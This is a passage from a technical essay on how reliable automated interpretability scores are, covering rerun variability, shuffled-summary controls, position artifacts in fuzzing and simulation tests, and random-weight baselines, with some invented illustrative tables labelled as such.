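A low ICC across text collections may reflect a real difference in how a feature behaves, for example in computer code and in Wikipedia, rather than a fault in the test. But scores also changed a great deal between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, and van der Ben and colleagues think differences in subject can't explain this. A score can also stay fairly stable when the summary changes. One feature was described as bacteria and infections on the Pile and as computer viruses on code, and its simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79.

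They also divided the variance among the four changes above and the type of SAE, leaving aside the differences between features. The type of SAE accounted for at most 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% and the text collection for 46%. The paper's text gives slightly different shares from its table, but in the same order. If one paper reports a higher score for its type of SAE than another does, the reason may well be its texts or its draw of examples.

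### Why the average hides this

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the ranking of features was much less repeatable. On average, only about one of the ten highest-scoring features in one draw was also in the top ten of another.

Suppose that 240 features are equally good and that each score is 0.6 plus a random error of about 0.06. The errors mostly cancel in the average, leaving an error of about 0.06 / √240, or 0.004, so the average barely changes when the test is repeated. The top ten does change, because it consists of the features with the largest positive errors, and repeating the test will put other features there.

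Detection makes this worse because its scores are coarse. With ten activating passages and ten others, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features in the draws. Many features tie, and the answer on a single passage can move a feature into or out of the top ten.

van der Ben and colleagues measure the overlap of two top tens with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, and report it as a multiple of chance. Converted back into features, their results for Pythia are approximately as follows. Chance alone would give about 0.4.

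| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Summariser | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Wording | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

Detection scores have a good ICC across summarisers (0.75), but only one of the top ten features is the same across them. A test can therefore be consistent over the whole range of features and still be unable to identify the best ones.

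In general language-model judging, too, the average changes less than individual results. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a judge with no changes moved the average by about one point but changed the outcome for 21% of the prompts. Results were more stable in *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, where between 86% and 90% of items got the same score in all five runs and the averages differed by at most 0.0017.

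Papers often print their best concepts as examples. If a researcher chooses them by their scores in a single run, some will have scored well by luck, and their scores will tend to fall in the next run. Scoring the chosen concepts again on fresh texts would give a fairer figure.

### What carries over to free highlighting

Neither Li and colleagues nor van der Ben and colleagues tested free highlighting. The later study also used very short passages, one layer from each of only two models, and a single scorer, Gemini Flash. *C²R* provides a little evidence about the effect of changing the scorer. It rescored SAE features with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE, so the change preserved much of the ranking but not all of it.

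ECO-Concept's scores should vary less than the simulation scores did, because GPT-4o-mini marks 100 whole reviews per concept. If errors in different reviews are independent, the random error with 100 reviews is about a third of what it would be with ten.

ECO-Concept also gives GPT-4o the ten strongest reviews instead of a random ten out of 100, so a rerun on the same collection uses the same examples. This makes the test look more repeatable than it would be on another collection.

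### Which steps to repeat

The right repetition depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

- Marking the same reviews again with the same summary shows how much GPT-4o-mini varies by itself.
- Marking new reviews with the same summary shows whether that summary's score depends on the choice of reviews.
- Drawing new examples, writing a new summary and marking new reviews shows how far the whole test can be trusted for this concept.
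- Training the classifier again from another random start is necessary for a claim about the training method.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend new draws as the default, because they are cheap and often reveal the most instability. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap of the top features is close to chance, with twice chance as the minimum. For a classifier with 20 concepts, the researcher should compare the top three or five, since two random top tens would already share five concepts.

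An easy way to get five draws is to split the reviews randomly into five parts and take each draw's examples and held-out texts from its own part. With 20 concepts and 100 texts per concept in each draw, GPT-4o-mini then marks up to 10,000 texts, instead of the 2,000 needed for one draw.

Repeating only the marking is less useful, although it can settle doubtful tokens. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same answers 50 times. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Eleven rounds of marking would take more computation than five new draws and would not show how the score changes with other examples or other reviews.

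### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher runs the whole test five times on a beer classifier with 20 concepts and computes a correlation for each concept in each draw. All the numbers here are invented. Four of the concepts have these scores:

| Concept | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
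| Price | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Faint praise | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Filler words | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

The interval is

mean ± 2.78 × *s* / √5

where *s* is the standard deviation of the concept's five scores. The factor 2.78 comes from the *t* distribution and allows for the fact that five scores give only a rough estimate of *s*. With two draws the factor would be 12.7, which makes the interval almost useless.

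Appearance is clearly the most understandable of the four. Price has a higher mean than faint praise, but it scored lower in two of the five draws, so the researcher shouldn't claim that people would find price clearer. The 0.35 in the second draw is also worth checking, because a poor summary may have caused it.

A concept may also get a summary in four draws and "No relation found" in the fifth. The researcher should report that too.

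Suppose that the variance within a concept averages 0.010 across all 20 concepts, and that the variance of the 20 means is 0.042. Each mean averages five draws, so random error contributes 0.010 / 5, or 0.002, to the variance of the means, and the variance between concepts is 0.040. The ICC, which is the reliability of a single draw, is 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.010), or 0.80. The reliability of the average of five draws is 0.040 / 0.042, or 0.95.

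A single draw has a typical error of √0.010, or 0.1, so two concepts' scores need to differ by about 0.28 for one draw of each to separate them with 95% confidence. If each score is the average of five draws, a difference of about 0.12 is enough.

Now suppose that the researcher tests a second classifier on the same five parts of the collection. The average over its 20 concepts is higher in four of the draws:

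| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Second classifier | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Difference | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Applying the same formula to the five differences gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.08. This interval includes zero, so the researcher shouldn't report the second classifier as better. A researcher who ran only the third draw would have found a lead of 0.07 and might well have published it.

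Even an interval that excluded zero would only show that one trained classifier has clearer concepts than another. Each classifier was trained from one random start, and another start could produce 20 different concepts. To compare the training methods, the researcher would have to train several classifiers with each method and calculate the interval from the variation between them.

The same caution applies to the number of concepts with a meaning. ECO-Concept's feedback seemed to add only one such concept on most datasets, and repeated draws would show whether that gain is more than chance.

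## Controls that show whether the summary earned the score

A score can be the same on every rerun even if the summary contributed nothing to it. ECO-Concept's prompt states that the classifier separates positive reviews from negative ones, so GPT-4o-mini might mark "great", "awful" and "delicious" in every review, regardless of the summary. For a concept that responds to praise, these marks would agree fairly well with the activations. In training, they would also shift many concepts towards the same opinion words.

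### Every summary against every concept

The simplest check is the shuffled-summary control, in which the researcher gives the marker a different concept's summary and keeps the texts, instructions and activations the same. If the score barely falls, the marker can score about as well without the right summary. Leaving the summary out is less reliable, because the incomplete prompt may change the marker's behaviour in other ways.

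When there are only a few concepts, a researcher can try every summary on every concept. The correlations in this table are made up for illustration. Each column uses the held-out reviews of one concept, and the matching summary is in bold.

| Summary given to the marker | Appearance | Price | Taste | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how the beer looks" | **0.82** | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| "mentions of price" | 0.06 | **0.64** | 0.30 | 0.45 |
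| "praise for the taste" | 0.09 | 0.01 | **0.66** | 0.44 |
| "the overall verdict" | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.35 | **0.47** |
| Average of the three wrong summaries | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The matching summary scores highest in every column, but by very different margins. Price and taste have nearly the same score, yet the right summary adds 0.62 for price and only 0.35 for taste. It adds just 0.03 for the verdict concept. The marker evidently marks opinion words in those reviews whichever summary it is given, so the 0.47 is almost no evidence of whether "the overall verdict" is a good description. The averages over all four concepts, 0.65 with the right summaries and 0.21 with the wrong ones, would hide these differences.

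The researcher can check whether the advantage is luck by comparing the average for the right summaries with the averages for random reassignments. Four summaries can go with four concepts in 24 ways, so even a perfect result would occur by chance 1 time in 24. Twenty concepts allow a much stronger test. The full table for 20 concepts would need up to 40,000 marked texts instead of 2,000. A single reassignment needs only another 2,000, though, and a few reassignments are enough to estimate the average for wrong summaries.

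A high score for a wrong summary can also mean that two concepts are nearly the same. If the summary of one appearance concept scores well on another appearance concept, the marker is using the summary properly and the classifier has a redundant concept. The researcher should check which wrong summaries score well. If they all do, as in the verdict column, redundancy doesn't explain the scores.

But the control is easy to pass. For a concept that responds only to praise for the taste, the over-broad summary "positive words" would still beat "mentions of price". A stricter comparison uses the summary of the most similar concept, or a version of the right summary with one detail changed.

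*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* includes a comparison of the second kind, on 80 artificial features that have high, middling and zero levels of activation. The wrong explanation was similar in length to the correct one and covered the same tokens, but swapped the high and middling levels. A score called DAME favoured the correct explanation for all 80 features, whereas yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scores did so for at most 22. This is expected, because a marker that answers only yes or no should give the same answers for both explanations. ECO-Concept's marks are also yes-or-no, so a summary that is wrong about which words activate a concept most strongly can still score well.

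### Clues in the way a test is built

A scorer can also do well by using clues left by how the researchers prepared the passages. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in fuzzing, the test in which the passages are already marked. Chen used runs stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features.

Chen studied 500 random features of GPT-2 small, using 1,001 stored runs. Most of the test passages that activate a feature are 17 tokens long. The software cut them around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them it falls on the ninth token, the centre. In the passages that don't activate the feature, the software chose the marked tokens by a fixed random procedure that rarely picked the centre.

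This lets a rule answer without reading the description or even the words. The table gives the balanced accuracy of two such rules and of the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of other passages rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Scorer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accept if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Accept unless the number of marks is the one used for inactive passages | 0.969 |
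| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 |
| Language models, all runs | 0.838 |

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the marks in the inactive passages were instead at random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9.

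The language models probably did not rely on the centre mark. For each of three models, Chen found 16 passages in which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The models correctly accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with no mark in the centre, and rejected all five inactive passages that had one. This is too few passages to rule out some use of the clue, and it is unclear whether the models used the number of marks. Even if they read every description carefully, a score of 0.84 doesn't show that they did, because a rule that requires no reading scores 0.98.

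EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the passages by default, but it leaves another clue by always marking the 25th of the 32 tokens in an inactive passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. A rule that rejects every passage with this mark would correctly classify all the inactive passages and 95.7% of the activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Chen also noticed that this software had shown the summariser 10 of each feature's 50 test examples, so those 10 weren't held out.

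Chen proves that no rule can do better than 0.5 from the marks alone if the marks in inactive passages follow the same pattern as those in activating ones. The patterns could be matched by copying the positions from a random activating passage, but Chen did not build or test such a set.

### Passages cut at random

The position clue also affects simulation. On the Neuronpedia passages, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.73. To remove the clue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Each of 49 features usually had ten passages, five with an activation and five chosen at random. On these passages, the same prediction gave a correlation of 0.003.

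The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a set of permitted answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 when it was given the right descriptions and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones, and the right description did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 and 0.019. Both models therefore used the descriptions. Chen proposes a general standard under which a score is evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and shuffling the descriptions removes the advantage.

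Llama only partly meets this standard. A baseline that uses the true activations to pick the best fixed position for each feature would score 0.171, and Llama beat it on just 25 of the 49 features. This baseline is very demanding, because nobody could choose those positions without knowing the true activations, but Jev beat it on 38 features.

Jev's average was 0.478 on the original Neuronpedia passages and 0.331 on the new ones. Some of the difference may come from changes in the length of the passages and the mix of active and inactive ones. The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. A test Chen had specified in advance did not show that the position clue distorts this order, but it covered only one scorer and 49 features. When Chen tried the test on artificial scores, it detected the distortion only once position accounted for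 about 60% of the mixture, so a smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Training makes such clues a bigger problem. Chen trained a small model to predict where features activate, using descriptions and passages from Neuronpedia, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, which is 83% as high. The model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193 on the randomly cut passages.

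### Finding the right text or the right words

A correlation computed over the tokens of many texts depends both on whether the marker puts more marks in the texts where the concept is more active and on whether it picks the right words within each text. In two invented reviews, "Hazy amber, bitter finish" and "Bought on sale yesterday", a concept for appearance has an activation of 0.8 on "hazy" and "amber" and 0 on everything else. The marker marks "hazy" and "bitter".

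Within the first review, the marks are no better than chance, because half of the words are active and one of the two marks is right. But the correlation over all eight words is 0.33, entirely because the review with activations also has the marks. Adding two more reviews with neither activations nor marks would raise the correlation to 0.43, although the marker would still be choosing words no better than chance.

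Chen separates the two parts with a standard formula. It splits each activation into the average for its text and the token's deviation from that average, and does the same for the marks. The deviations in each text add up to zero, so the products of averages and deviations cancel out, which leaves

*r* = *r*<sub>within</sub> × √((1 − *A*)(1 − *S*)) + *r*<sub>between</sub> × √(*A* × *S*)

*A* is the share of the variance in activations that lies between texts, and *S* is the same share for the marks. *r*<sub>within</sub> is the correlation of the deviations, and *r*<sub>between</sub> is the correlation of the averages, with longer texts counting for more. In the two-review example, *r*<sub>within</sub> is 0, *r*<sub>between</sub> is 1, and *A* and *S* are both ⅓, so the total is ⅓.

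On the randomly cut passages, about 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from within the passages and 0.045 from between them, so Jev was mainly finding the right tokens. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's original study, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160. But about 0.027 of this 0.037 lead came from between the texts, which means Jev was only slightly better than GPT-4 at finding the right tokens.

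Because OpenAI mixes top-activating texts with random ones, differences between texts are especially useful for predicting activations. A predictor given only the average activation of each text would score 0.288 on these neurons, far more than GPT-4 did. Even a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227, because OpenAI's files list the five top-activating texts first. Chen found this rule only after looking at the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it wasn't given the order of the texts. But the rule shows how high a score can get without picking out individual words.

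### What can still help a marker that highlights freely

ECO-Concept's marker gets an unmarked text, so it can't use the position or number of existing marks, but it could still benefit from the position of words. If a researcher shortened the reviews to windows around the strongest activation, a marker that favoured the middle would score too well. Using whole reviews, as Sun and colleagues do, avoids this, but position can still matter. If reviewers tend to describe a beer's look before its taste, marking the opening sentence of every review would produce some agreement with an appearance concept. A simple control is to divide each review into ten equal parts, calculate the concept's average activation in each part across other reviews, and use these ten averages as predictions.

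Differences between reviews matter less when all the held-out reviews strongly activate the concept, as they do in ECO-Concept. They matter more if the researcher adds random reviews to catch over-broad summaries, in which case the within-review correlation should be reported separately.

Words typical of the task are probably the most important clue for ECO-Concept, because the prompt names the task and many concepts in a review classifier likely involve opinions. To measure their effect, the researcher can ask GPT-4o-mini to mark whatever is relevant to the review's rating, without mentioning any concept, and use those marks as a baseline for all 20 concepts. If the marks based on the summary "praise for the taste" have a correlation of 0.66 and the baseline marks have 0.60, most of the agreement comes from knowing the task.

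### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling the summaries tests whether the marker needs the right one, but not whether the network had to learn anything before its concepts could be described. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

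They used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model,
- the model as it was before any training,
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size,
- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept,
- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token.

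The last version serves as a noise control, because nothing in its input identifies a word. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random features and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Heap and colleagues show these results only as curves, but they also print AUROC scores for individual features chosen at random. The table summarises the first 11 of these scores for three versions of Pythia-6.9B, taken from the same layers.

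| Version | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.91 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Random weights, trained word vectors | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| Noise control | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.57 |

The trained model has the higher average, but 11 features per version are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Both versions differ from the noise control by much more.

A network with random weights can score this well because it still processes the same word consistently. Each time "record" appears, it enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers transform it by the same rules. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to "record". One such feature scored 0.969 with a description about documents, achievements and keeping track of information. In the noise control, "record" has a different vector each time, so the SAE has no consistent response to find.

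Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Entropy is near zero if one token accounts for almost all of the activation. It rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones, where features with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. For example, one in a late layer of Pythia-6.9B responded to parts of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", and scored 0.900.

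The high scores are reasonable as a measure of comprehensibility, because a feature for the word "record" is understandable even in a network that has learned nothing. But a high average is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. The results also don't show that SAEs on trained models find only simple features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. The study covers a single family of models, and the trained and randomised versions were easier to tell apart in the smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a model with one layer.

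*Jumping Ahead* reports results for the opposite combination, a random SAE on a trained language model. The random SAE's features scored much worse in simulation than those of trained SAEs, although their average correlation was still clearly above zero. This suggests that the search for sparse features contributes a lot to the score, whether or not the underlying network has learned anything. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tests. *Jumping Ahead* also scored its descriptions on the same texts Gemini Flash had used to write them, which may have raised the random SAE's score.

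For ECO-Concept, a researcher could replace RoBERTa's weights with random ones, train the 20 prototypes and the classifier as usual, and run the test on the resulting concepts. The researcher could also keep RoBERTa's weights but shuffle the labels of the training reviews, so that the ratings had no connection to the words. If about as many concepts still had a meaning as with the real labels, the task could not be what made them understandable. The concepts might still help explain the classifier's predictions.

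### Marking with a plain word list

Many features in randomised networks are little more than single words, so one control can match words without a language model. The researcher collects the words with high activations in the summariser's ten examples, then marks every occurrence of them in the held-out reviews. For concept 7, the list might contain "hazy", "amber", "cloudy", "foam" and "head". This control would miss "murky" and "copper" if they weren't in the examples, and it would wrongly mark "head" in "went straight to my head". A good summary should help the marker avoid both mistakes.

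Suppose the concept is active on 200 words in the held-out reviews, and 150 of these are on the list. The list has a recall of 0.75. If the marker finds 135 of the listed words and 35 of the 50 unlisted ones, its overall recall is 0.85, only slightly higher. But its recall on the unlisted words is 0.70, while the list's is zero, so the summary conveyed more than a set of examples. If the marker had instead found 145 listed words and 5 unlisted ones, its overall recall would have been 0.75, the same as the list's, and its recall on the unlisted words only 0.10. The researcher should also check precision on the unlisted words, because a marker could find most of them by marking almost everything.

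If the list does as well as the summary, the concept may still be easy to understand. A reader who wants to know what activates it might even find the five words more useful than a general phrase that makes the concept seem broader than it is.

A second word list can test for the problem described at the start of this section. It contains common opinion words rather than words from one concept's examples, and the researcher uses the same list for every concept. In the invented table, this list would probably do nearly as well as "the overall verdict" on the verdict concept and much worse than "mentions of price" on the price concept.
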